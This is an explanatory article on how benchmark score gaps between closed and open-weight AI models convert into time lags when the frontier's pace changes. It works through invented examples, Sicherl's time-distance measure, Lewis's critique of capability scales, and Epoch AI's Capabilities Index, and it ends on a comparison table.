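# Converting benchmark score gaps into time lags when the pace of frontier progress changes

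## Benchmark scores, the frontier and two ways to say how far behind a model is

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface. The best closed models have generally scored higher on tests than the best open-weight ones. Analysts report this gap either in points, as the difference between the best closed and open-weight scores, or in months, as how long ago the best closed model scored what the best open-weight model scores today.

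There is no fixed rate for converting a model's gap in points into a delay in months. The conversion depends on how fast the best closed-model score has been rising, and that pace changes. As a result, the gap in points can shrink while the delay in months grows.

### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, that testers give to many models to compare them. FrontierCode 2.0, which the company Cognition launched in October 2026, has 132 programming tasks from open-source projects. Marking is based on whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes rankings, ran every task three times per model. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 46%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%.

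A score of this kind is a share of tasks passed, so it cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that models of different ability can therefore all score 0% or all score 100%, and the benchmark separates models only between those limits. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the floor is around 25%, because a model can score that by guessing. The score plotted against a model's underlying capability forms an S-curve, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. A percentage point near either end therefore represents a larger difference in capability than one in the middle. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it barely distinguishes them.

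Many published scores combine several tests or use human votes instead of reporting a percentage on a single test. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Arena is a site where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into chess-style ratings, which have no fixed maximum. Other indexes, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), fit a statistical model to results on many tests and give each AI model one capability number. All of these scores are given in "points", but a point on one scale has no fixed relation to a point on another.

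A model's score also depends on its settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where it cost about ten times as much per task. Comparisons over time usually use each model's best result, as Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* does in its charts of open-weight and closed models. That seems reasonable for studying what models can do at all, but less so for studying what a customer with a budget will get.

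### Which models count as open

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, including on private machines that nobody monitors. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but permanently loses those options if it releases the weights.

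"Open-weight" is a weaker label than "open source", although people often use the terms interchangeably. The standard definition of open source also requires a release to disclose enough information about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases, and none met that requirement. Downloadable weights are the relevant test for measuring how far behind open models are, and most trackers use it.

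The date on which a model becomes open can still be ambiguous, because a developer may offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights later. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as the top open-weight model, with a score of 46, and noted that its weights were not yet out. The best models available for download that day scored 32. The weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, so an analyst who counts from the announcement will put the best open model in late October 14 points higher than one who counts from the release of the weights.

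### The frontier as a running maximum

To compare two groups of models over time, analysts first reduce each group to a single line, called its frontier. On any given day, the frontier is the highest score of any model in the group released by then. It stays flat until the day a new model beats the record, when it rises to that model's score.

Most releases do not move the frontier. Of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), only 23 scored higher than every earlier one. The other 301 may have been cheaper, smaller or better at something the index does not cover.

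Applying the running maximum sometimes takes judgement. A strict running maximum would have put Solar Mini at the top of the open-weight group in early 2024, but yaroslavvb left it out. The index's tests are hard enough for current models, so models from that period scored near the floor, where rankings are noisy. The index placed Solar Mini above Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 2 70B, which were stronger models at the time. The closed frontier has a different problem. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) draws it from publicly available models only, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

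### Both numbers on one small chart

Suppose a benchmark scored from 0 to 100 has seven results in a year, four from closed models and three from open-weight ones. The models and scores are invented.

| Release date | Model | Score | Closed frontier | Open frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Closed A | 30 | 30 | none yet |
| 1 March | Closed B | 45 | 45 | none yet |
| 1 May | Closed C | 60 | 60 | none yet |
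| 1 June | Open X | 44 | 60 | 44 |
| 1 August | Open Y | 38 | 60 | 44 |
| 1 October | Open Z | 58 | 60 | 58 |
| 1 November | Closed D | 66 | 66 | 58 |

Open Y scored below Open X and so did not move the open frontier.

On 1 December, the closed frontier stands at 66 and the open frontier at 58. The **score gap** is the difference between the two frontiers on the same day, here 8 points. It is a vertical distance on a chart of scores against dates, and Epoch AI calls it the "vertical" gap.

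The **time lag** is the horizontal distance, or the time since the closed frontier first reached or passed the open frontier's present score. On 1 December, the open frontier's score is 58. The closed frontier passed that level on 1 May, when Closed C raised the record from 45 to 60, so the lag is seven months.

The score gap and the lag respond to different events. The score gap was 2 points on 31 October and rose to 8 the next day, when Closed D came out. The lag did not jump, because a new closed record doesn't change the date when closed models first passed 58. The lag grows by one day every day until an open-weight model sets a new record. It was five months when Open Z came out on 1 October and seven months by 1 December, although Open Z's score had not changed. Some trackers report the lag on the day of an open release and others report it as of today, which gives a larger figure whenever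 the open record is a few weeks old.

The same two measurements can be made on real charts. In data from 17 June 2026, yaroslavvb found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a level that a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached 3.4 months before GLM-5.2 came out. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, which put the open frontier 9 points behind.

### Who needs which number

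Someone choosing a model to use this week needs the score gap, because they are weighing quality against price, speed and privacy among models that exist now. The date when a closed model first reached the open model's level doesn't matter for that choice. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* offers to help people choose a model and provider for their own use. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. It also reported that the best model that fits on one server was ten points behind the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was twenty-three points behind. Those figures would help a company decide whether to buy a server much more than a lag in months would.

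A score gap is also enough to show who is ahead at a given time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, compares open and closed models only by the difference in their Arena ratings. The best closed model led the best open one by 174 points in May 2023, by 7 in August 2024 and by 49 in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 stood at 1,503 and GLM-5 at 1,454. On that scale, open models nearly drew level and then slipped back. The ratings alone are not enough to work out how long open models would take to make up the lost ground.

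Someone planning for the spread of a dangerous capability needs to know how long it will take to reach open-weight models. Suppose a closed model can carry out much of a cyberattack, and its developer limits the danger by monitoring use. Sooner or later an open-weight model will probably be able to do the same thing without the monitoring. AISI describes the interval as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems to strengthen computer networks before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders can't schedule that work from a gap of eight benchmark points, but they might be able to if they knew the lag was seven months.

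The planner wants a forecast, but the lag measures the past. In the invented chart, open-weight models on 1 December are where closed models were seven months earlier. That does not mean an open-weight model will score 66 seven months after Closed D did. This would be a fair guess if the lag stays the same, but a poor one if open developers' access to computing power, data or the outputs of closed models changes.

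### Why one number does not give the other

The frontier rate is how fast the closed frontier rises, in points per month or per year, and it links the score gap to the lag. If this rate stayed constant, converting between the two would be trivial and it would hardly matter which one people quoted.

The invented chart shows that the score gap and the time lag can move in opposite directions when the pace of progress changes. On 1 June, the day Open X came out, the closed frontier stood at 60 and the open frontier at 44, a gap of 16 points. Closed models had passed 44 on 1 March, so the lag was three months. By 1 December the score gap had halved to 8 points, but the lag had more than doubled to seven months.

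Closed models gained 30 points between January and May and only 6 more by December. While they were improving quickly, a 16-point gap amounted to a few months. After they slowed down, an 8-point gap amounted to more than half a year. Open models were therefore catching up in points while falling further behind in months, and both readings of the chart are correct. When closed models speed up, open models can fall further behind in points even as the lag in months shrinks. Scores near a test's ceiling distort the comparison further because they bunch together regardless of how the models are progressing.

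Some published figures give the gap in points and others give it in time, usually without the rate of progress needed to convert between them. Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026 and reported that "the open weights gap widens from 3 points to 12". The 3 came from the previous version of the index, which used a partly different set of tests. On 3 December, Raschka reported that the leading open-weight model was 93 days behind on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate scale built for comparisons over time. To convert the 12 points into months, a reader would need to know when closed models first scored 46 on the new version of the Intelligence Index.

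## The arithmetic that links a score gap to a time lag

Converting a gap in points into a lag in months requires the closed frontier's recent scores. The time lag is the length of the **lookback window**, which runs from the date when the closed frontier was at the open frontier's current score to today.

### The gap is the lag times an average rate

Let F(t) be the closed frontier's score on date t, and O(t) the open frontier's. The score gap is

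G(t) = F(t) − O(t).

The time lag L(t) is the number that satisfies

F(t − L) = O(t).

Substituting F(t − L) for O(t) in the formula for the gap gives

G(t) = F(t) − F(t − L).

The gap is therefore the number of points closed models have gained since the window began. Points gained over any period equal the length of the period times the average rate of gain, so

**G = L × (average frontier rate over the lookback window).**

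The identity holds exactly for any frontier that rises continuously, even if its pace varies. Real frontiers rise in steps, so the first closed model to reach an open model's score usually exceeds it, and the identity is then off by the difference.

People often convert a gap into months by dividing it by the frontier's current rate of progress. This gives the right lag only if the current rate equals the average rate since the frontier was at the trailing model's score, which it generally won't if the rate has changed in that time. Suppose closed models have long gained 8 points a year and the best open model is 8 points behind, so the lag is 12 months. If closed models then start gaining 16 points a year, dividing by the new rate gives a lag of 6 months on the day of the change, although no model's score has moved.

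To find the lag, the analyst works backwards through the closed models' record until the points gained add up to the gap. The identity can't replace this step, because the average rate depends on where the window starts, which is what the analyst is trying to find. Suppose closed models gained 8 points in the past six months and were gaining 8 points a year before that. The past six months then account for 8 points of a 10-point gap, and the three months before them account for the other 2, so the lag is nine months.

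If the rate only rose or only fell during the window, the rates at its two ends are enough to set limits on the lag. In the example just given, dividing 10 points by the present rate of 16 points a year gives 7.5 months, and dividing by the earlier rate of 8 gives 15 months, so the true lag must lie between the two.

The economist Pavle Sicherl described the same relationship in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (1987). To compare two groups, such as men and women by wage, he measured both the gap between them on one date and the time between their reaching the same level. If each group grows at a constant percentage rate, the lag is the logarithm of the ratio between their levels, divided by the leading group's growth rate. For a given ratio, faster growth means a shorter lag, so two indicators can show the same disparity on one date but very different lags.

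### When the gap and the lag move in opposite directions

Differentiating the formula for the gap shows how it changes over time:

G′ = F′(t) − O′(t).

The gap shrinks when the open frontier is rising faster than the closed frontier is rising now.

For the lag, differentiate both sides of F(t − L) = O(t). The chain rule gives F′(t − L) × (1 − L′) = O′(t), and rearranging gives

L′ = 1 − O′(t) / F′(t − L).

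The lag shrinks when the open frontier is rising faster than the closed frontier was when it had the same score. Dividing the current open rate by that earlier closed rate gives the number of days of past closed progress that open models cover in one day. If open models gain 12 points a year, and closed models were gaining 8 points a year at the same score, open models cover 1.5 days of past closed progress each day, so the lag falls by half a day per day.

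The formula for L′ does not include the closed frontier's current rate, F′(t), so the lag in the invented chart did not jump when Closed D came out. A burst of closed progress affects the lag only later, when open models reach the scores that closed models passed through during the burst.

The score gap and the time lag move in opposite directions exactly when open models' rate of improvement lies between the closed frontier's current rate and its rate at the start of the lag window.

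| Open frontier's rate | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than both closed rates | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Lower than both closed rates | Grows | Grows |
| Higher than the closed rate at the start of the window, lower than the present one (closed models have sped up) | Grows | Shrinks |
| Lower than the closed rate at the start of the window, higher than the present one (closed models have slowed down) | Shrinks | Grows |

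If the closed frontier has risen at a constant rate, the two closed rates are equal and no open rate can lie between them, so the gap and the lag always rise and fall together.

### A speed-up and a slow-down in numbers

The first example is a speed-up. Epoch AI's index shows that the frontier did accelerate in 2024. In this example, closed models gain 8 points a year before the change and 16 after it, while open models gain 12 points a year throughout. At the change, open models are 8 points and 12 months behind.

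Over the next six months closed models gain 8 points and open models gain 6, so the gap widens from 8 points to 10. The open frontier is now 2 points below the level closed models had reached when they sped up. Closed models passed that score three months before the change, because they were then gaining 8 points a year. Adding the six months since the change gives a lag of 9 months, three months shorter than at the change, even though the score gap is wider.

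In the slow-down, closed models go from gaining 16 points a year to gaining 8, and open models again gain 12. When the pace changes, open models are 8 points and 6 months behind. Over the next three months, closed models gain 2 points and open models gain 3, so the gap shrinks to 7 points. Open models are now 5 points below the score closed models had when they slowed down. Closed models covered those 5 points in 3.75 months, at 16 points a year. Adding the three months since the change gives a lag of 6.75 months, up from 6.

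The table follows both cases for a year, with gaps in points and lags in months. The "quick estimate" is the gap divided by the closed frontier's current rate of progress.

| Months since the change | Speed-up: gap | Speed-up: lag | Speed-up: quick estimate | Slow-down: gap | Slow-down: lag | Slow-down: quick estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 10.5 | 6.75 | 7 | 6.75 | 10.5 |
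| 6 | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 8 | 10.7 | 8 | 8 | 5.3 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

For the first eight months, the quick estimate gets the direction wrong as well as the size. After the speed-up it rises while the true lag falls, and after the slow-down it falls while the true lag rises. The quick estimate divides the score gap by a constant, so it always rises and falls with the gap.

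The score gap and the lag move in opposite directions only until month eight, when open models reach the score at which the closed frontier changed pace. After that, the quick estimate is correct again because the whole lookback window lies after the change. In the speed-up case, the lag then starts to grow, since open models gain 12 points a year over the same range of scores that closed models covered at 16. In the slow-down case, both the gap and the lag shrink, and open models draw level two years after the change. Anyone who extrapolated the falling lag from the first eight months of the speed-up would have predicted that open models were about to catch up, when they were falling steadily further behind in score.

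Both cases reach a lag of exactly eight months in month eight for the same reason. On the day of the change, open models were 8 points behind the closed frontier and gaining 12 points a year, so they needed eight months to reach that day's closed level. This wait is the forward-looking lag, which depends on the open frontier's future rate instead of the closed frontier's past rate. By the time open models reach that level, eight months have passed since the closed frontier was there, so the forward-looking lag on the day of the change equals the backward-looking lag on the day they arrive. The two can differ when measured on the same day. On the day of the change, the backward-looking lag was 12 months in one case and 6 in the other. Sicherl kept the two apart for the same reason, noting that policy can still influence the forward-looking lag, while the backward-looking one is a historical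 fact.

### Stretching the scale changes the gap and leaves the lag alone

Rescaling a benchmark does not change the time lag as long as the scores stay in the same order. Suppose someone replaces each score x with h(x), where h is any function that preserves that order, such as a logarithm, a square, or a curve that stretches the top of the scale. If the closed frontier on some past date had the same score as the open frontier today, the two scores still match after the change. The equations F(t − L) = O(t) and h(F(t − L)) = h(O(t)) therefore give the same lag L.

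Rescaling the scores with a function h changes the gap to h(F(t)) − h(O(t)), which can have a different size and even a different trend. In the speed-up example, closed models might score 20 and open models 12 at the change, then 28 and 18 six months later. The gap grows from 8 to 10 in raw points, but shrinks from 0.51 to 0.44 in natural logarithms, which compare the scores as ratios. The lag falls from 12 months to 9 on both scales, so the gap and the lag move in opposite directions in raw points but both shrink in logarithms.

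The derivatives show why rescaling the scores doesn't change the lag. Rescaling multiplies each rate by the slope of h at the score where the rate applies. O′(t) and F′(t − L) apply at the same score, so the multiplier cancels in their ratio. It doesn't cancel in the difference between O′(t) and F′(t), because those rates apply at different scores. Whether closed models have sped up also depends on the scale, because stretching the scale near the top can turn steady frontier progress into accelerating progress.

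The same thing happens with real data. Sicherl (1999), in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, followed the number of internet hosts (computers connected to the internet) per 10,000 people in European countries. Between the end of 1996 and August 1999, Finland went from 612 to 931 and Slovenia from 70 to 116. The difference grew from 543 hosts to 814, which suggests Slovenia was falling behind, but the ratio fell from 8.8 to 8.0, which suggests it was catching up. The time lag, which doesn't depend on whether one subtracts or divides, grew from 2.9 years to 4.8.

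The cause was slow growth in Slovenia, which took 32 months to go from 70 hosts to 116. Finland had covered the same range within 1994. Slovenia was growing proportionally faster than Finland was at the time, but much more slowly than Finland had at the same level, which is the slow-down row of the table above. Sicherl warned that the data may have exaggerated Slovenia's slowdown, so the size of the lag is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the disagreement between the difference and the ratio.

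AI indexes also have adjustable scales. Epoch AI sets its Capabilities Index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and says it may revisit these anchors. If it set them 40 points apart instead of 20, every score gap would double, but the time lags would stay the same.

Lizka (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, warning against interpreting slopes and jumps on most benchmark charts because a test's designer can make the same improvement look large or small by clustering tasks around one level of difficulty. Lizka writes that benchmarks can still show lags, but that catching up means little once every model has hit the same ceiling.

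### Lewis's case that capability has no interval scale

If analysts knew that some scale measured capability correctly, they could compute gaps on that scale and ignore the others. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026, published with support from the research organisation Forethought) that no such scale exists.

A gap needs what he calls an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Benchmark scores form an interval scale only as counts of tasks passed. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test has 50% more correct answers than one who gets 4, but it doesn't follow that the first student is 50% better at maths.

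Lewis separates two steps in reaching such a conclusion, one from the score to what the test measures and another from there to the ability people care about. Claims about which scorer is better hold up fairly well, because a loose positive relationship at each step is enough to make the higher scorer probably the better one. Claims about how much better require something close to an exact law at each step. In his football example, a stopwatch measures running speed very well, and faster players are better, other things being equal, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't a 10% better player.

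He then considers the main candidates for a better scale. Chess-style ratings have a real unit, the odds of winning, and being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. But a model that beats another at programming contests 999 times out of 1,000 is not necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports how many minutes a software task takes a human if a given model can complete it half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. Lewis rejects the premise that capability is proportional to minutes, although they look like a natural unit, because one version update would then have added more capability than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Taking the logarithm of the minutes avoids this result, but then the analyst has chosen the scale because its results look sensible.

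The Epoch Capabilities Index is harder to criticize. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, uses an assumed S-shaped curve to convert the distance between a model's capability and a test's difficulty into an expected score. Lewis objects that the curve determines the size of the units. On Epoch AI's curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a typical test counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves would give different ratios, and the data give little basis for choosing between them. He notes that a straight line cut off at both ends, also tested in the paper, explained 87% of the variation, compared with 86% for the S-curve.

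He thinks the choice of curve is fairly minor because it changes the overall picture little. He is more concerned about the assumption that one curve, shifted and stretched, fits every test, from chess puzzles to science questions. Without that assumption, the method recovers only the order of the models. The scale could then be stretched by any amount at any point, which is also why he doubts that the 2024 speed-up in the index has to reflect a real acceleration.

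Epoch AI, by contrast, calls its scale linear and says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" at 100 and at 140, although other quantities need not rise in proportion to the index. People's impressions are a weak check on that claim. The Rosetta Stone paper estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the later step less impressive. The paper suggested that its estimates for the older models might be unreliable, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had dulled people's reaction. Lewis thinks the step sizes come from the statistical model's assumptions and were never likely to match anyone's impressions.

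His argument leaves some room for comparing sizes. He accepts that people can roughly rank some differences without a scale. For example, the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. He also accepts that capability is closer to proportional to Epoch AI's index than to some absurd transformation of it. So a large change in the gap between open and closed models probably means something. But a drop from 8 points to 7 is weak evidence that the gap has narrowed if an equally defensible curve would turn the decrease into an increase.

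This criticism largely doesn't apply to the lag, which is calculated using only the models' ranking and dates. Even if Lewis is right that nobody can say how much better GPT-5 is than GPT-4, we could still say when an open model first matched GPT-4.

### What a month is worth, and who counts as level

The lag is robust in this way because it does not measure the size of the score gap. In the speed-up table, the lag is 9 months both six and twelve months after the change, but the gap is 10 points at the first date and 12 at the second. Scores rise more in nine months of fast progress than in nine months of slow progress, but the lag is the same in both cases.

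How much the extra capability matters depends on the use. For an autopilot, Lewis suggests, almost all the value may lie in removing the last fraction of a percent of errors. For scientific discovery, a model that succeeds only occasionally may already be very valuable. A company whose open model is six months behind might therefore be missing very little, or it might be missing the one improvement that made the product usable. Lewis would rather discuss such questions in meaningful units, such as what customers will pay for an upgrade or, in security, the number of incidents and the price of insurance, although those figures arrive late and are hard to interpret.

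Lags are also imprecise when the closed frontier was rising slowly at the start of the window. An error of 2 points in the open model's score moves the lag by about three months if closed models were gaining 8 points a year at that level, and by six weeks if they were gaining 16. Where the frontier was nearly flat, ordinary noise in the scores can shift the lag by a year.

The invariance also requires that the rescaling keep every model in the same order. Composite indexes can easily break this condition, because changing the weights in an average of several tests can change the order. Three invented models illustrate this.

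| Model | Release | Coding score | Maths score | Equal weights | Coding weighted 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed A | March | 60 | 54 | 57 | 58.2 |
| Closed B | September | 80 | 60 | 70 | 74 |
| Open X | December | 70 | 40 | 55 | 61 |

With equal weights, closed models had passed Open X's score by March, so in December the lag is nine months. With coding weighted at 70%, Closed A falls short of Open X and no closed model matches it until September, so the lag is three months. Only the weights differ between the columns. They can change the order of the two models because Closed A is better at maths and Open X is better at coding. If one model beat the other on both tests, no choice of positive weights could reverse their order.

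Mixed results like these occur on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with a separate top tier for the hardest ones. Lizka gives rough figures for two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. One solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the top tier, and the other solved about 60% and 5%. The second model has the higher weighted average unless the top tier counts for more than about 57% of the total.

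A statistical index's weights are estimated from the data, so the order of models can change without anyone intending it. Epoch AI refits its whole index when new results come in, and says that values may shift slightly even for models whose own results have not changed. A slight shift is enough to change a lag by months if it moves an old closed model from just above the open frontier to just below it. Lewis raises a slower version of the problem. If designers keep adding hard coding tests, coding counts for more in the index, and models that are strong at coding move up relative to the rest.

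Open-weight developers may also tune their models more closely to the tests. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that they do, and that the gap to closed models could be larger than its index shows. The measured lag would then also be too short, because an open model with an inflated score matches a later closed model than it should. Rescaling can't correct this error, because it changes the spacing between models and the error is in their order.

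## Epoch AI's index: a faster frontier and two estimates of the open-weight lag

Epoch AI has published the score gap between open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, along with the time lag and the frontier rate, so readers can check the conversion on real data. In the first five months of 2026, open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind. Epoch AI's fitted rate for the closed frontier is about 15.5 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take just over six months. The difference of about two months comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up.

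### How Epoch AI fits the index

Epoch AI notes that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to follow a trend. Its index drew on more than three dozen benchmarks at its launch in October 2025.

The fit assigns one number to each model and two to each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point.

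Scores rise faster with the index on a benchmark with a higher slope. WeirdML, a coding test, and ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

The S-curve becomes a straight line when each score p is replaced with its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The formula is then logit = α(C − D), so the capability difference between two models can be estimated from a single benchmark by dividing the difference between their logits by the slope, α. On ARC-AGI, scores of 25% and 72% have logits of −1.10 and 0.94. Dividing the difference of 2.04 by the slope of 0.21 gives 9.7, which matches the original 10 points except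 for rounding.

The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. It can compare two models that were never scored on the same test, provided other models and tests connect them. It uses no release dates or information about developers or computing power, so the method does not force the frontier to rise steadily.

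The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The index sets both by anchoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If new results change the estimated distance between those two models, every other gap on the scale changes too.

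In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. Previously it estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the index on many random samples of the benchmark results and measuring how much the scores vary. The new method is Bayesian. It starts with very broad assumptions about each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, then uses the benchmark results to narrow them to a probability distribution. A model's published ECI is the average of its distribution, with a 90% interval around it. The method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The two anchor models have no interval because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

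Epoch AI switched its index to a Bayesian model to better justify its uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

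### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Closed models set all 17 data points in the running maximum, so the overall frontier and the closed frontier are the same on this index. Epoch AI fitted two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 breakpoint dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 index points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards.

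Two segments always fit at least as well as one straight line, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. Both measures favoured two segments, by ratios of about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1. Epoch AI also resampled the 17 frontier points 2,000 times, and two segments did better in about 90% of the samples on the first measure and 80% on the second.

The 90% interval is 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one. These ranges don't overlap, so the speed-up looks fairly secure. Its size is much less certain, since the later rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and it could have happened any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete also sped up in 2024, but the increase was 40% and came in October.

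The earlier rate averages over very uneven progress. In Epoch AI's data the record went from 104 in December 2021 to 119 in March 2022, and GPT-4 took it to 126 a year later. Over the next 13 months it rose by only 1.5 points. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain because few benchmarks cover those models, although it says that leaving them out doesn't substantially change its conclusions. Using the average of 8.3 to convert a gap into a lag could be badly wrong for a particular lookback window. A window that mostly covers the year after GPT-4 would need a rate of less than 2 points a year.

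### What 8 points are worth at each rate

If open models are 8 points behind and the whole lookback window lies on one side of the break, the lag is 8 divided by the frontier's rate of progress on that side.

| Period | Frontier rate, points a year (90% interval) | Lag for an 8-point gap, months |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8.3 (6–11) | 11.5 (8.7–16) |
| After April 2024 | 15.5 (13–18) | 6.2 (5.3–7.4) |

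The high end of each interval becomes the low end of the range in months, because a faster frontier means a shorter lag. The two ranges of months don't overlap. Even if open models had stayed exactly 8 points behind closed models throughout, their lag would have fallen by almost half.

The lag would have fallen over about six months. To keep the gap at 8 points after the break, open models would also have had to gain 15.5 points a year, over a range of scores that closed models had passed through at 8.3 points a year. Each day, open models would have covered 1.85 days of closed models' past progress, so the lag would have shrunk by 0.85 months every month until it reached 6.2 months in mid-October 2024.

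These intervals cover only uncertainty about the rate. Epoch AI's interval for the gap in early 2026, after the break, is 7 to 11 points. At a rate of 15.5 points per year, that range gives lags of 5.4 to 8.5 months.

### The rate in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress might be accelerating smoothly, which the study that found the April 2024 break had not done. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability and checked their predictions over the following six months. There was strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the measures, including the ECI. The best description overall was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and a trend two to three times as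 steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that did show one rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. A conversion rate from the ECI may therefore be wrong for other skills. Lags also differ between skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the open-weight lag at six to seven months on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index.

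In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the two trend lines and found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models. An 8-point gap equals about 7 months of progress at the first rate and 16 months at the second.

Neither rate includes the jump between the lines. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6 on 12 September 2024, so every open model with a score between those two has the same lookback date. Phi-4 led the open-weight models with a score of 131.0 when it came out on 12 December 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 overtook it two weeks later with 133.1. That 2-point gain equals about a month and a half of progress at 15.5 points a year, but the lookback date stayed at 12 September.

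Claude Fable 5.2 then set a new record of 174 on 9 November 2026, up from the previous record of 169, which Bogaart and colleagues attribute to GPT-6 Astra. The September trend line predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the interval. It is about 6 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend at 14 points a year.

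The trend line and the new score come from different versions of the index, since Epoch AI fitted the line to data from 1 September and later switched to the Bayesian method. Comparing them still seems reasonable because both versions use the same two anchors, and the average shift in scores between versions, about one point, is small next to the 6 points by which the new score exceeds the trend.

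The current frontier rate is much harder to estimate. The record rose from 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5, on 9 June to 169 on 8 November, a rate of about 16 points a year. Extending the period by one day to include Fable 5.2 raises the rate to 27 points a year. An 8-point gap would be a lag of six months at the first rate and three and a half months at the second. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. A few more releases should show whether the frontier has sped up again or one model arrived early.

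### Two estimates of the open-weight lag

Epoch AI has published two estimates of the distance between open and closed models on the index, in October 2025 and May 2026.

| | October 2025 estimate | May 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to October 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| Average lag | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) | 4 months |
| Average score gap | 7 points (90% interval 0–14) | 8 points (90% interval 7–11) |
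| Averaging of the lag | Across score levels | Across days |
| Condition for catching up | No statistically significant difference | Open model ahead in at least 5% of resampled fits |

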